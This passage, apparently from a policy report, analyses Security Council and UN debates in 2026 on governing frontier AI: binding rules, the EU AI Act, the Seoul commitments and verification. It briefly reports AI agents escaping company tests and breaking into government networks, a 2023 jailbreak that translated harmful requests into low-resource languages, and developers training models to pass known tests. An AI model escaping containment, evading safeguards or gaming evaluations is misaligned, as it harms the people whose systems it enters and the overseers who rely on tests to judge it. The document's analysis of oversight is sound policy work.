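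WAICO is not part of the UN, which is hard to reconcile with China's demand for a UN lead. Chinese officials can reply that any country may join and that the organisation will support the UN's work. But if WAICO promotes one method of testing models and Britain's G20 plan promotes another, the world will have the split standards that Fu warned about. The two methods could still be compatible if the technical staff talk to each other early enough, which will depend partly on whether Western governments take an interest in an organisation that China founded.

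### Ishaq Dar's speech

Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, came closer than Fu to asking for limits on the technology. His first priority was to keep human judgement and control at every stage of design, development and use, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He said people must decide how AI systems are structured, and limit how fast their capabilities grow and what kinds they acquire. Kratsios had told the same meeting that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

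Dar also warned that attempts to control the pace of frontier AI development could become a new form of gatekeeping. He said a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace and restrictions held the others back.

These two demands are compatible only under some kinds of rule. If governments banned anyone from training a model larger than today's largest, OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep what they have and nobody could overtake them. A duty to test every model above a high level of ability, by contrast, would fall almost entirely on the current leaders and cost Pakistani companies nothing for years. Dar's position therefore favours rules on testing and release over restrictions on who may buy chips.

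Pakistan has experienced this kind of exclusion. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales of nuclear technology. The group made an exception for India in 2008 but has never made one for Pakistan. The suppliers had good reasons for caution, since the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Dar did not draw the comparison in the reported speech, but this history helps explain why a Pakistani minister would suspect that safety rules might depend on a country's political ties.

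Dar also said that decisions about AI could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals", because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reported that he welcomed the recognition that no single company or country could manage the risks, and that competition was driving a race "no one can win safely".

His fourth concern was a new arms race. Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan’s commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026) highlighted his call for restraint and for confidence-building measures, which reduce the chance of one side misreading the other. India and Pakistan already have one such measure, a 2005 agreement to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. Dar worried about miscalculation and "compressed decision-making", which are serious dangers for two neighbours with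 nuclear weapons. If an AI system reports an incoming attack and recommends an immediate response, officials may have only minutes to work out whether it is wrong.

He wanted similar tools for "foundational" AI systems, presumably the general-purpose models that companies build other products on. The US–China channel for AI incidents, agreed two days later, is one such tool, but Pakistan is not part of it.

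Dar was clearer than Fu about where governments should negotiate. He wanted open forums under the UN in which every country could take part. The Security Council, with fifteen members, is not such a forum. Dar welcomed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in 2026. He also said that governments should avoid fragmenting AI governance, yet Pakistan was joining WAICO, which is outside the UN. He presented it as a concrete step towards AI "for good, and for all".

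### Congo, Liberia and four members without reported statements

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Council that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She said they should not simply receive standards and norms they had little part in creating, and that AI should not repeat the economic imbalances of past decades. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and much of its tantalum, a metal used in electronic components, but other countries do most of the profitable manufacturing. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, quoted her speech as an example of a wider demand that week.

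Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence. He said that a technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", and he warned against both too much regulation and too little, especially for cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The News International reported these remarks, but it also placed an actor and a UN envoy at the session, and neither was among the four invited speakers. The newspaper may have mixed several events from the same week, so the remarks are less certain than Wagner's.

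The accounts by 尚 and 谭, The News International and Dunya News do not include statements by the other four elected members outside Europe. Only the UN's meeting record or those members' own missions can establish what they said, and their other actions are only a partial guide.

- **Bahrain** signed both the 21 September call and the Paris Call.
- **Colombia** was not among the first signatories of either text. It belongs to the OECD and accepts that organisation's non-binding AI principles, which say little about agents that escape a test.
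- **Panama** was not among the first signatories either, which does not show whether it opposed the demands.
- **Somalia** was also absent from both lists. It belongs to the A3, the Council's group of three African members, with Congo and Liberia.

The reported remarks by Wagner and Brown don't establish Somalia's view. They differ in subject and tone, and neither account presents them as a joint African statement. The A3 does often speak as a group, and Liberia began coordinating both it and the ten elected members on 1 August, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Flexes Diplomatic Muscle At UN* (2026).

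### The case for a wider say in the rules

Most governments would have to accept rules on frontier AI despite having no frontier company to regulate. Their complaint is partly about risk, because a country poorer than Australia would have fewer specialists to notice an intrusion by an American AI agent and less influence in Washington afterwards. They are in a similar position to people living downstream of another country's dam, who have a fair claim to a say in how safely the owner runs it.

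If the countries with frontier companies make all the decisions, everyone else, including people in Kinshasa and Karachi, depends on the judgement of leaders they can't vote out. Dunya News reported that one of those leaders, President Trump, had called concerns about AI risk a "hoax".

A wider group of test writers would also probably find more gaps in a model's safeguards, because the people who write a test decide what it looks for. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got round the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Developers have since improved their safeguards, but an evaluator in California may still not think to test a model in Lingala.

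An AI standard written by a small group of countries could become compulsory in practice for others that had no vote on it, as has happened with rules against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which has about forty members, sets the world's standards in that field. They are not legally binding, but the task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Pakistan spent four years on the list, Panama was on it from 2019 to 2023, and the task force added Congo in 2022. None of the three is a member, though regional bodies give them an indirect voice, and some of the task force's criticism of them was deserved.

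Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the General Assembly's debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022. He asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. Secretary-General Guterres compared AI with climate change and said that developing nations should have an equal voice on both.

These governments also hope AI will help their economies grow. The World Bank has said that AI could allow developing countries to achieve a century of development in a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa is much smaller, a gain of about 4% over ten years under the right conditions. The World Bank's condition weakens the case that safety rules would be the main obstacle to these gains. Around 600 million people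 in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, so they would gain little even if the United States lifted all its controls on chips.

Fairness justifies giving poorer countries a place in the drafting and money for their own evaluators. It is a weaker reason to delay every rule until all states agree. The United States and China would still have to enforce most of the rules, and a negotiation among 193 states could take a decade. Countries with no frontier AI companies would be among those left unprotected in the meantime.

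### What wider access can spread

The objection to China's support for open models is that people with harmful aims can download them too, which makes misuse harder to manage. France and Amodei had both raised misuse in the Council, though neither was speaking specifically about open models.

When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can watch for dangerous requests, close accounts and repair safeguards that someone has broken. It loses these options once it publishes the weights, even if the model turns out six months later to be good at designing toxins. Governments should therefore be more careful about publishing the weights of a very capable model than about selling access to it, even if most users are harmless.

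Keeping models closed also has dangers. Xinhua reported that Bengio named three major threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Open models make catastrophic misuse harder to prevent but can reduce concentration of power, because a government or business with its own copy depends less on a few companies. Such dependence is a weakness, as Anthropic showed in September 2025 when it stopped offering its models to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Open models can also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July.

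Defining access more precisely removes much of the conflict. Wagner asked for a part in creating standards, which spreads no dangerous ability. Training for officials, reliable electricity and cheaper use of models on a company's servers carry little extra risk. Chips are a harder case, because the same data centre can serve a country's hospitals or train a powerful model. The conflict is greatest over the downloadable weights of the most capable systems, but most poor countries can benefit greatly from much less capable models.

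Fu wanted both open-source development and a firm response to misuse by terrorists, but in the reported speech he did not explain how to reconcile them. One sensible compromise would be for independent experts to test very capable models before developers publish the weights. The experts would need to test the models with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. Developers could then publish the models that pass and hold back the others until defences improve.

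### Where these governments disagree

China and Pakistan are close partners, yet Dar's speech in some ways criticized both AI powers. Beijing is surely one of the "capitals" that he said should not decide for everyone, although he probably did not mean to attack China, since he supports WAICO. Fu criticized countries that use their lead to exclude others. In the reported speech, he did not say that the leading developers should go more slowly, and slowing down would hurt Chinese companies trying to catch up with American ones.

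The elected members also disagree about which forum to use. Dar wanted the whole UN membership involved, while Brown thought the Council had a clear responsibility of its own. Both could be satisfied if the Council dealt with attacks and emergencies and a body of all UN members wrote the general rules, but someone would still have to decide which incidents were serious enough for the Council.

The disagreement over outside testing could be harder to settle. Bahrain has signed a demand for such testing, and Pakistan might accept it if the evaluators came from more than a few Western countries. China would have to open DeepSeek and Moonshot to the same tests as OpenAI and Anthropic. If China refused, Pakistan and Congo would have to choose between their demand for a say in safety and their access to Chinese models.

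## Whether AI safety belongs in the Security Council

Kratsios warned the Security Council against global governance of AI while taking part in a Council meeting about AI. His position was consistent because the Council can involve itself at three levels, and a government may accept one and refuse the next. At the lowest level, members only discuss AI. At the next level, the Council recommends measures, such as reporting serious incidents to other governments, and each state decides whether to comply. At the highest level, the Council imposes a legal obligation on every UN member.

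### What each objector refused

The governments that resisted a larger role for the Council in late 2026 drew their lines in different places:

| Government | Discussion | Recommendations | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accepted, if it does not lead to global governance | Not addressed directly | Refused |
| Russia | Doubted, but took part | Prefers specialised forums | Refused; each state decides on controls |
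| China | Accepted | Not ruled out | Not requested; wants a framework with broad consensus |
| Pakistan | Accepted | Wants restraint in military uses | Wants general rules written in forums open to all states |

Russia came closest to rejecting all three levels. In September 2025 it questioned how AI as a general theme related to the Council's mandate, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that Russia had also worried that the Council would pre-empt the results of other UN talks on cyberspace and autonomous weapons. But Russia has not applied this objection strictly, since it joined the other members in a presidential statement on science and security in October 2024.

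Egypt, which had no seat on the Council in 2026, made the most precise objection to Council-imposed obligations. At a Council debate on cyber threats in June 2024, it said the Council should not act as "a legislative body that attempts to set norms and rules" for all states. It wanted that work done mainly under the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. A government could hold this view and still welcome frequent Council meetings on AI.

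Recommendations are therefore the least contested way for the Council to do more than talk. None of the four governments in the table explicitly ruled them out in the reported speeches, though Russia came close by preferring other forums. The United States would probably oppose any recommendation to create a new body.

### Whether a danger without an aggressor can threaten the peace

The Council must find a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter before it can impose obligations. Governments usually think of such a threat as an army, a dictator or a terrorist group. An AI agent that escapes a company's test has no political aim, and its developer may be as alarmed as everyone else.

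Security Council Report described the UN Charter as technology-neutral, since its main rules on peace and security concern the effects of an act, not its means. The International Court of Justice took the same approach in 1996, when it said the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. The Charter also does not require anyone to be at fault. The Council's findings under Article 39 are more political than legal, so no court has to agree in advance that a danger qualifies.

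The Council has treated general dangers as threats to international peace and security before. In January 1992, its members' leaders declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction such a threat, without accusing a particular state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council said the same of any act of international terrorism. So a general danger can legally count as a threat if enough members want it to.

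AI accidents are a harder case than these. When the Council called Ebola a threat in 2014, the disease had killed more than 2,000 people and was overwhelming three countries. AI agents had done nothing comparable by September 2026. Members would have to act on a forecast of much worse accidents, and they disagree about how likely those are. Misuse fits the Council's existing work more easily, because a terrorist who uses a model to make a toxin resembles the dangers it already deals with.

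The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* found that governments and lawyers had done little to work out what AI means for Article 39. It argued that the founders designed the Council for identifiable actors and conduct that others can attribute to them. This describes the problem with anonymous cyberattacks well, but it fits the July break-in poorly because everyone soon knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI. The difficulty for the Council was that OpenAI is a lawful company based in a country with a veto, and it had not meant to attack anyone.

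A finding under Article 39 also doesn't oblige the Council to use its strongest powers. The Ebola resolution mostly urged states to help. In 2020 the Council used weaker wording for COVID-19, calling it "likely to endanger" international peace and security, a phrase from the part of the Charter on settling disputes peacefully.

Article 34 of the UN Charter allows the Council to investigate any situation that might lead to friction between countries. If an American AI agent attacked servers in Shanghai, Chinese suspicion of the US government would probably be enough to justify an investigation. The Council could then establish the facts and recommend a way to prevent retaliation without deciding that AI in general threatened the peace. Article 34 seems a better legal basis for handling accidents than Article 39, at least until one causes mass casualties.

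### Resolution 1540 as a precedent

Resolution 1540 of 2004 is the best example of the Council making a general rule about a dangerous technology. President George W. Bush asked for it in September 2003. A few months later, the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network showed how private dealers could spread nuclear technology across several countries. Existing treaties dealt mainly with what states could have or share, and many countries lacked adequate laws covering private individuals.

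The five permanent members negotiated the text among themselves for months before sharing it with the ten elected members. After complaints about secrecy, the Council held an open debate in which dozens of other states could speak. China got the sponsors to remove a reference to interdiction, the interception of suspicious cargo. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously under Chapter VII on 28 April 2004. Russia, the United States, Britain and France were among its sponsors.

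The resolution prohibited states from helping non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also required states to pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, transporting or using such weapons, and to secure sensitive materials and control their export. Each government could choose its own legal methods.

The Council created a committee of its fifteen members, helped by outside experts, to monitor compliance. States had to report within six months on what they had done. Most missed that deadline, though about 185 of the UN's 193 members have since reported at least once. The experts record each country's laws in a table that shows the gaps, and the committee connects governments that need help with others that can offer it. The committee has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. A country can therefore have excellent laws and still guard its laboratories badly.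 The committee was meant to last two years, but the Council has repeatedly extended its mandate, now until November 2032.

Critics mainly objected to how the Council had made the rule. States normally accept new legal duties by joining a treaty, which their parliaments can debate and reject. Here fifteen governments created a duty for all the others, with no end date. India warned that this would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, and it rejected outside instructions on matters for its own parliament. Pakistan, then a Council member, also doubted that the Council should legislate for the world, but it voted in favour after the sponsors made changes. It holds a seat again in 2026 and still prefers rules that all states have negotiated.

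The sponsors replied that a treaty would take years, during which terrorists could buy the materials. They also argued that the rules had to be universal because a smuggler needs only one country with weak laws. Their case was strong in an emergency, but it would become much weaker if the Council used it for every technology that worried its members.

### How an AI resolution would compare

A resolution requiring incident reports from AI developers could borrow a good deal from Resolution 1540. It could let each government write its own law, and it could create a committee to receive national reports. It would also have the same justification, since a developer could otherwise move to a country without rules.

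The differences are larger, however. Resolution 1540 relied on treaties that most states had already joined and that defined chemical and biological weapons fairly well. No treaty defines a frontier model or a serious AI incident, so the Council would have to write the technical standard as well as the law. It is badly suited to that because models change within months and a permanent member could veto any later correction to the text.

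Resolution 1540 was also aimed at people acting outside the law. It defined a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities it covers. That definition includes a terrorist cell, but not OpenAI or DeepSeek testing a model its government allows it to build. An AI resolution would have to regulate ordinary business at some of the most valuable companies in the world. The permanent members already had most of the controls that 1540 required and were asking other states to adopt them, but most of the burden of a resolution on frontier AI would fall on two permanent members, the United States and China.

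A narrower resolution, built on Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, would avoid some of these problems. Resolution 1540 already requires states to ban private groups from developing such weapons, with or without AI. The Council could ask the 1540 Committee to review whether national laws cover companies whose models help people develop them. This would need no new institution and no definition of frontier AI, so it has a better chance of being adopted than a general resolution, but it would not address agents that escape during tests.

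### Speed, authority and the veto

The Council has a practical advantage because it is the only UN body that can meet within hours and make decisions that apply everywhere. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in several countries, the Council could bring the developer's government and the victims' governments into one room, ask for the facts and tell states to cooperate. A public meeting would also make it harder for the developer's government to stay silent.

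But the Council is quick only when its permanent members agree. The World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020, but the Council did not adopt its first resolution on the disease until 1 July. The United States and China had spent much of that time arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization. An AI accident could easily cause a similar dispute, because the company responsible would probably be American or Chinese. Its government would have a reason to play down the accident and could veto any resolution about it.

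Despite this serious weakness, the Council can still be useful. A veto cannot stop a meeting or prevent Australia from describing what an American agent did to its website. The two powers may also both want the Council's help when neither knows who controls an agent. They would then need a trusted way to exchange facts more than a new rule.

The Council's narrow membership is a stronger objection to it setting AI safety rules than to it acting in an emergency. People can accept a small group making urgent decisions in a crisis, but they have much less reason to accept that group writing permanent rules for everyone.

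### What the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue can do

Russia and Pakistan can point to other UN forums that already deal with AI, including the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Security Council Report, the Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and it presents a report each year to the Dialogue, which meets alternately in Geneva and New York.

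The Panel and the Dialogue are better suited than the Council to the slow work of deciding what the evidence shows and what most countries could accept. The Panel can explain what happened in an incident without having to decide who should be held liable. The Dialogue gives countries such as Bangladesh and Kenya a chance to object to a definition before governments copy it into their laws.

Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel is designed for emergencies. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, too late to help a country whose power network fails before then. The Panel can publish a short brief between its annual reports, as it did on the July break-in, but it cannot order a company to hand over records. The General Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so an agent that leaves a company's laboratory and enters a military network would fall partly outside their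 remit but clearly within the Council's.

The two bodies are therefore a good reason for the Council not to write general standards, but they don't justify ignoring AI. The Council could invite the Panel's co-chairs to give regular briefings like the one Bengio gave in September, and leave the Dialogue to discuss rules. The Stimson Center reported in its account of the September 2025 debate that Slovenia had proposed similar regular briefings on how AI affects peace and the situations on the Council's agenda. Such briefings would alert members to problems before they became crises, without requiring any government to accept a new rule.

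### What the Council's meetings have produced

The Council has been much more willing to meet about technology than to agree on it. From 2016 to 2025 it held 23 meetings specifically on technology, nearly two-thirds of them informal, according to Security Council Report. They produced one stand-alone text, the presidential statement of October 2024, which Switzerland wrote and in which the Council promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. That statement covered science in general. The formal AI meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 led to no resolution or presidential statement of their own.

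An early draft of the Swiss text would have applied the promise to peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention, but one member had that passage removed. Switzerland and others also failed to get regular analysis from the Secretary-General. In 2021, Estonia dropped a draft statement on cybersecurity after consulting the other members separately and finding that they disagreed about international law and about overlap with the General Assembly.

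In their joint statement of December 2025, Slovenia and its three partners promised to "remain seized of" the implications of AI, a diplomatic phrase that means they will keep following the subject. They took no position on AI governance. The Stimson Center thought the careful wording reflected disagreement about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

The Council became more active on AI in late 2026. On 2 September, three weeks before the French briefing, members held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in conflict prevention. The Council also has a new informal expert group on technology and security, which held its first meeting on 18 November, according to Global Issues. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March to give members a regular place to learn about the subject and bring it into their other work. The group could make later meetings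 better informed and less dependent on which country holds the presidency.

The group is a useful step but weak evidence that the Council has accepted a role in AI safety. Members set up a similar informal group on climate and security in 2020. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on conflicts. Twelve members voted for it, India voted against and China abstained. After years of meetings and an expert group, the objectors were still not persuaded that the subject belonged in the Council.

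The Center on International Cooperation argued that when states repeat ideas such as meaningful human control in the Council, they help to form customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. That may happen over time, particularly for weapons. But such rules depend on what states do as well as what they say, and American and Russian statements against international control are also part of the record. On frontier AI, states have still done far too little to create a legal duty.

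### The debate of 24 November

Latvia brought technology back to the Council two months after the French briefing. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026) lists technology and Ukraine among the priorities of the country's first presidency. The open debate on 24 November was about resolving conflicts during rapid technological change, and members and guests talked largely about war.

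Secretary-General Guterres suggested a division of work that answers part of the dispute. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said governments should use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to agree on minimum standards for frontier systems and on methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also wanted governments to work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He said the Council had a separate "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace.

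He was much more specific about weapons than about escaped agents. He called for talks on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons and said that only people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted direct lines of communication between governments to prevent miscalculation. Those lines would also help after an AI accident.

Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, accepted the Council as a place to discuss military dangers. He called for restraint and said that nobody should use AI to target the systems that control nuclear weapons. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) presented the speech as a request for the Council to establish strict global guardrails. But Shah also said that governments should address the development and use of technology in UN forums open to all countries, which suggests he wanted a wider forum than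 the Council for general rules.

The week before the debate, around 100 countries failed to secure negotiations in Geneva on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, Global Issues reported. In September Russia had cited the same Geneva process as proof that expert forums work, but the process runs by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. Moving AI safety to a similar forum would let more countries block an agreement than the five that hold a veto in the Council.

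### What would show that the Council has taken a role

Another meeting would be little evidence that the Council considers AI safety within its competence, since the presidency can arrange one without any agreement on substance. A presidential statement naming loss of control as a risk to international peace would be much better evidence, because all fifteen members would have to accept it. So would a separate agenda item on AI, a request for regular reports from the Secretary-General, or a recommendation that states warn one another about escaped AI agents. A finding under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace would settle that the Council considers itself competent, and binding duties would show that it was prepared to act.

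A refusal could be formal, such as a veto justified on the ground that AI belongs elsewhere, or it could happen quietly. The expert group might stop meeting after its founders leave the Council, or later presidencies might return to drones and disinformation and never invite the Scientific Panel. Under the alphabetical rotation, Russia, Britain and the United States will all hold the presidency by the end of August 2027. Britain could use its turn to connect the Council's discussions with its G20 plan, and it would be telling if it chose another subject.

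The response to the next serious incident will matter more than any planned debate. Australia announced the intrusion into its health statistics site at a press conference rather than in the Council. If an affected government writes to the Council, gets a meeting and obtains an account from the developer's home country, the Council will have a working role even without a new resolution. Affected countries that take the matter only to Washington or Beijing will have decided that the Council is not the place to fix AI failures.

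## Whether rules should bind, and who would check them

Council members also disagreed on whether international AI rules should be legally binding. The table gives each member's position in 2026, based on its reported remarks and the declarations it signed. "Not stated" means reports of a government's remarks contain no such request. "Not known" marks the three members whose remarks the news reports left out.

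| Member | Asked for binding rules | Asked for common standards | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not stated | Yes | UN as the "main channel" |
| France | Unclear | Yes | UN |
| Russia | Opposed | Not stated | Specialised forums for governments |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | G20 |
| United States | Opposed | Not stated | National governments |
| Bahrain | Unclear | Yes | Possible new institution, explored by UN members |
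| Colombia | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| DR Congo | Not stated | Unclear | Not stated |
| Denmark | Unclear | Yes | Possible new institution, explored by UN members |
| Greece | Yes | Not stated | New international body |
| Latvia | Unclear | Yes | Possible new institution, explored by UN members |
| Liberia | Not stated | Not stated | Security Council |
| Pakistan | Unclear | Not stated | UN forums open to all states |
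| Panama | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Somalia | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Greece is the only clear yes in the first column. Its foreign minister, Giorgos Gerapetritis, called for international rules on licensing, supervision and sanctions, and for a body to monitor the technology, according to Lykavitos.gr's *Γεραπετρίτης στον ΟΗΕ* (2026). He said it was an illusion that AI companies could regulate themselves. Sanctions make sense only if there is a legal duty, so his request counts as a call for binding rules. But the newspaper Makedonia reported that he made it at an event Greece and India organised alongside the General Assembly, and a speech there commits a government less than one in the Council.

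The positions of Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia are unclear because the 21 September call they signed includes mandatory testing but does not specify who would make it mandatory. France's position is also unclear. Barrot told the Council that the world must regulate AI as it had once regulated the atom (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Nuclear regulation rests on treaties and inspectors, so the comparison suggests binding rules. But Barrot did not ask for a treaty in his reported remarks, and the Paris Call that France produced in November is voluntary.

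Pakistan wanted limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but limits can be legally binding or voluntary. "Guardrails" and "governance" are just as ambiguous. The News International summed up China's position as a call for shared global governance, which does not show whether the rules would bind. China has a yes in the second column because Fu Cong asked governments to align their technical standards. Congo's foreign minister wanted a part in writing standards, which is more about who drafts them than whether they should exist.

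Britain's entry may surprise anyone who heard Miliband say that the company executives were warning governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world". Burnham had told the General Assembly that basic decisions about AI were too important to leave to chance, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian news item. The two ministers asked other countries only for agreed standards, though both remarks sound like arguments for a law. Kratsios objected to constraining AI with a "new global governance structure". That objection might not apply to a voluntary test that needed no new organisation, so the American entry on standards is "not stated" rather than "opposed".

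### Competition and the case for binding rules

The main argument for binding rules is that, without them, careful companies lose out to their competitors. Suppose two developers each have a model nearly ready. If one spends three more months testing while the other releases, the careful company loses customers, income and perhaps its best researchers. Each might be willing to wait if the other did too. A rule that binds both would keep either from falling behind the other because it was careful.

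In April 2025, OpenAI said in its safety policy that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to check that the overall risk would not rise much. Under this policy, the least careful company can still lower the standard for the others.

According to Stanciuc's report, Bengio told the Council of AI companies, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He is right that nobody forces a company to release a model it considers dangerous. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and a rule that bound every company would prevent that. Bengio's own proposal, a licence for frontier AI, would be such a rule.

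A binding rule helps only against the competitors it covers. A treaty that restrained American companies but not Chinese ones would turn a race between companies into a race between countries, which is roughly what Washington fears. The argument for binding rules is therefore also an argument for including both countries and detecting violations by either.

### The case for voluntary standards

Governments can agree on voluntary standards faster than binding ones and revise them more easily. The EU's AI Act shows how slow law can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the original text had almost nothing on general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for these models during the negotiations, and those rules began to apply in August 2025. A treaty among rival powers would probably take even longer.

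AI also changes quickly. Legislators often define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. Developers have since found that a model can also improve by using more computation on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. Technical staff can correct a voluntary standard within months, while a treaty amendment may need approval from dozens of parliaments.

But binding rules can be flexible if the treaty includes a way to update them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without ratifying the change. An AI treaty could similarly require testing and let experts update the tests. International aviation rules also leave governments some freedom. Countries must either follow the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization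 or notify it of where their own rules differ, and its auditors check how well each country oversees safety.

Voluntary standards also have the advantage of including governments that would reject a treaty. How much this helps depends on whether companies and governments keep their promises, and three existing instruments now offer some evidence on that.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

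A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details of the Act. A company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the law. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and generally expects independent evaluators to examine the riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the law. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal harmed the public much less than it would have under a purely voluntary system.

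The Act may not cover the incidents that worried the Council, because it excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. A company whose agents escaped during an internal test could argue that the Act did not yet apply. The code includes risk management throughout a model's life, which supports the opposite view, and regulators or courts will have to settle the question. It is also too early to tell whether the Commission's new power to impose fines changes what companies do.

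### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from the organisation's own members, but a year later it had not taken effect.

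The convention would do little about escaped agents even if every signatory ratified it. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must apply it to public authorities, but they have much more choice about how to deal with private companies. It exempts activities that protect national security and excludes national defence altogether. Countries would report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors. The convention has more legal force than the Seoul commitments described below, but its terms are less demanding for OpenAI.

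Its drafting history is also discouraging for advocates of a treaty. The United States, Britain and other countries wanted looser rules for private companies, and the negotiators weakened the text to keep their support. The Trump administration then lost interest in international AI rules. Governments that weaken a treaty to attract a powerful country may be left with a weaker treaty and still not secure that country's participation.

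### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company was to define what level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. A company that couldn't do this would not develop or deploy the model. The companies chose their own limits, and nobody was assigned to check them.

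The commitments had mixed results. By 2025, the evaluator METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Few had such a policy before 2023, so the commitments probably helped make them normal. But several signatories missed the deadline, and the policies differ so much that outsiders can't easily compare them.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians also accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's safety information only weeks later. Google said it was meeting the commitments. The dispute could not be settled because the commitments don't appoint anyone to judge compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed them, and their policies did not prevent the break-ins of 2026.

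Even so, the Seoul promises made later laws easier to write. The EU's code of practice calls for safety frameworks much like those the companies had already published. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Because companies had already produced these documents, no one could plausibly claim that legislators were demanding the impossible. This record supports starting with voluntary standards, provided that governments later turn the most important ones into law.

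### What verification would require

If the United States and China promised that no company would release a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, each would want to know whether the other's companies were complying. Checking this would require access to the models, a common test, evaluators both sides trusted, and protection for commercial and military secrets.

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators should be able to inspect a model's internal workings and retrain it slightly, as well as question it. Evaluators also need to know that the company later releases the same model they tested. A developer can help them check this by computing a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which changes if anyone alters even one number. The evaluators record the fingerprint when they test the model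 and compare it with the released model's.

A common test must produce the same result whoever runs it. Evaluators have to agree on the questions, the tools an agent may use, the number of attempts it gets and the score that counts as dangerous. Government institutes from several countries, including Britain, Japan and Singapore, have run joint tests since 2024 and found that small differences in set-up can change the results. The language of the test matters too. The UN Scientific Panel warned in a November 2026 brief that models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). Evaluators must also keep some questions secret, or developers will train their models to pass.

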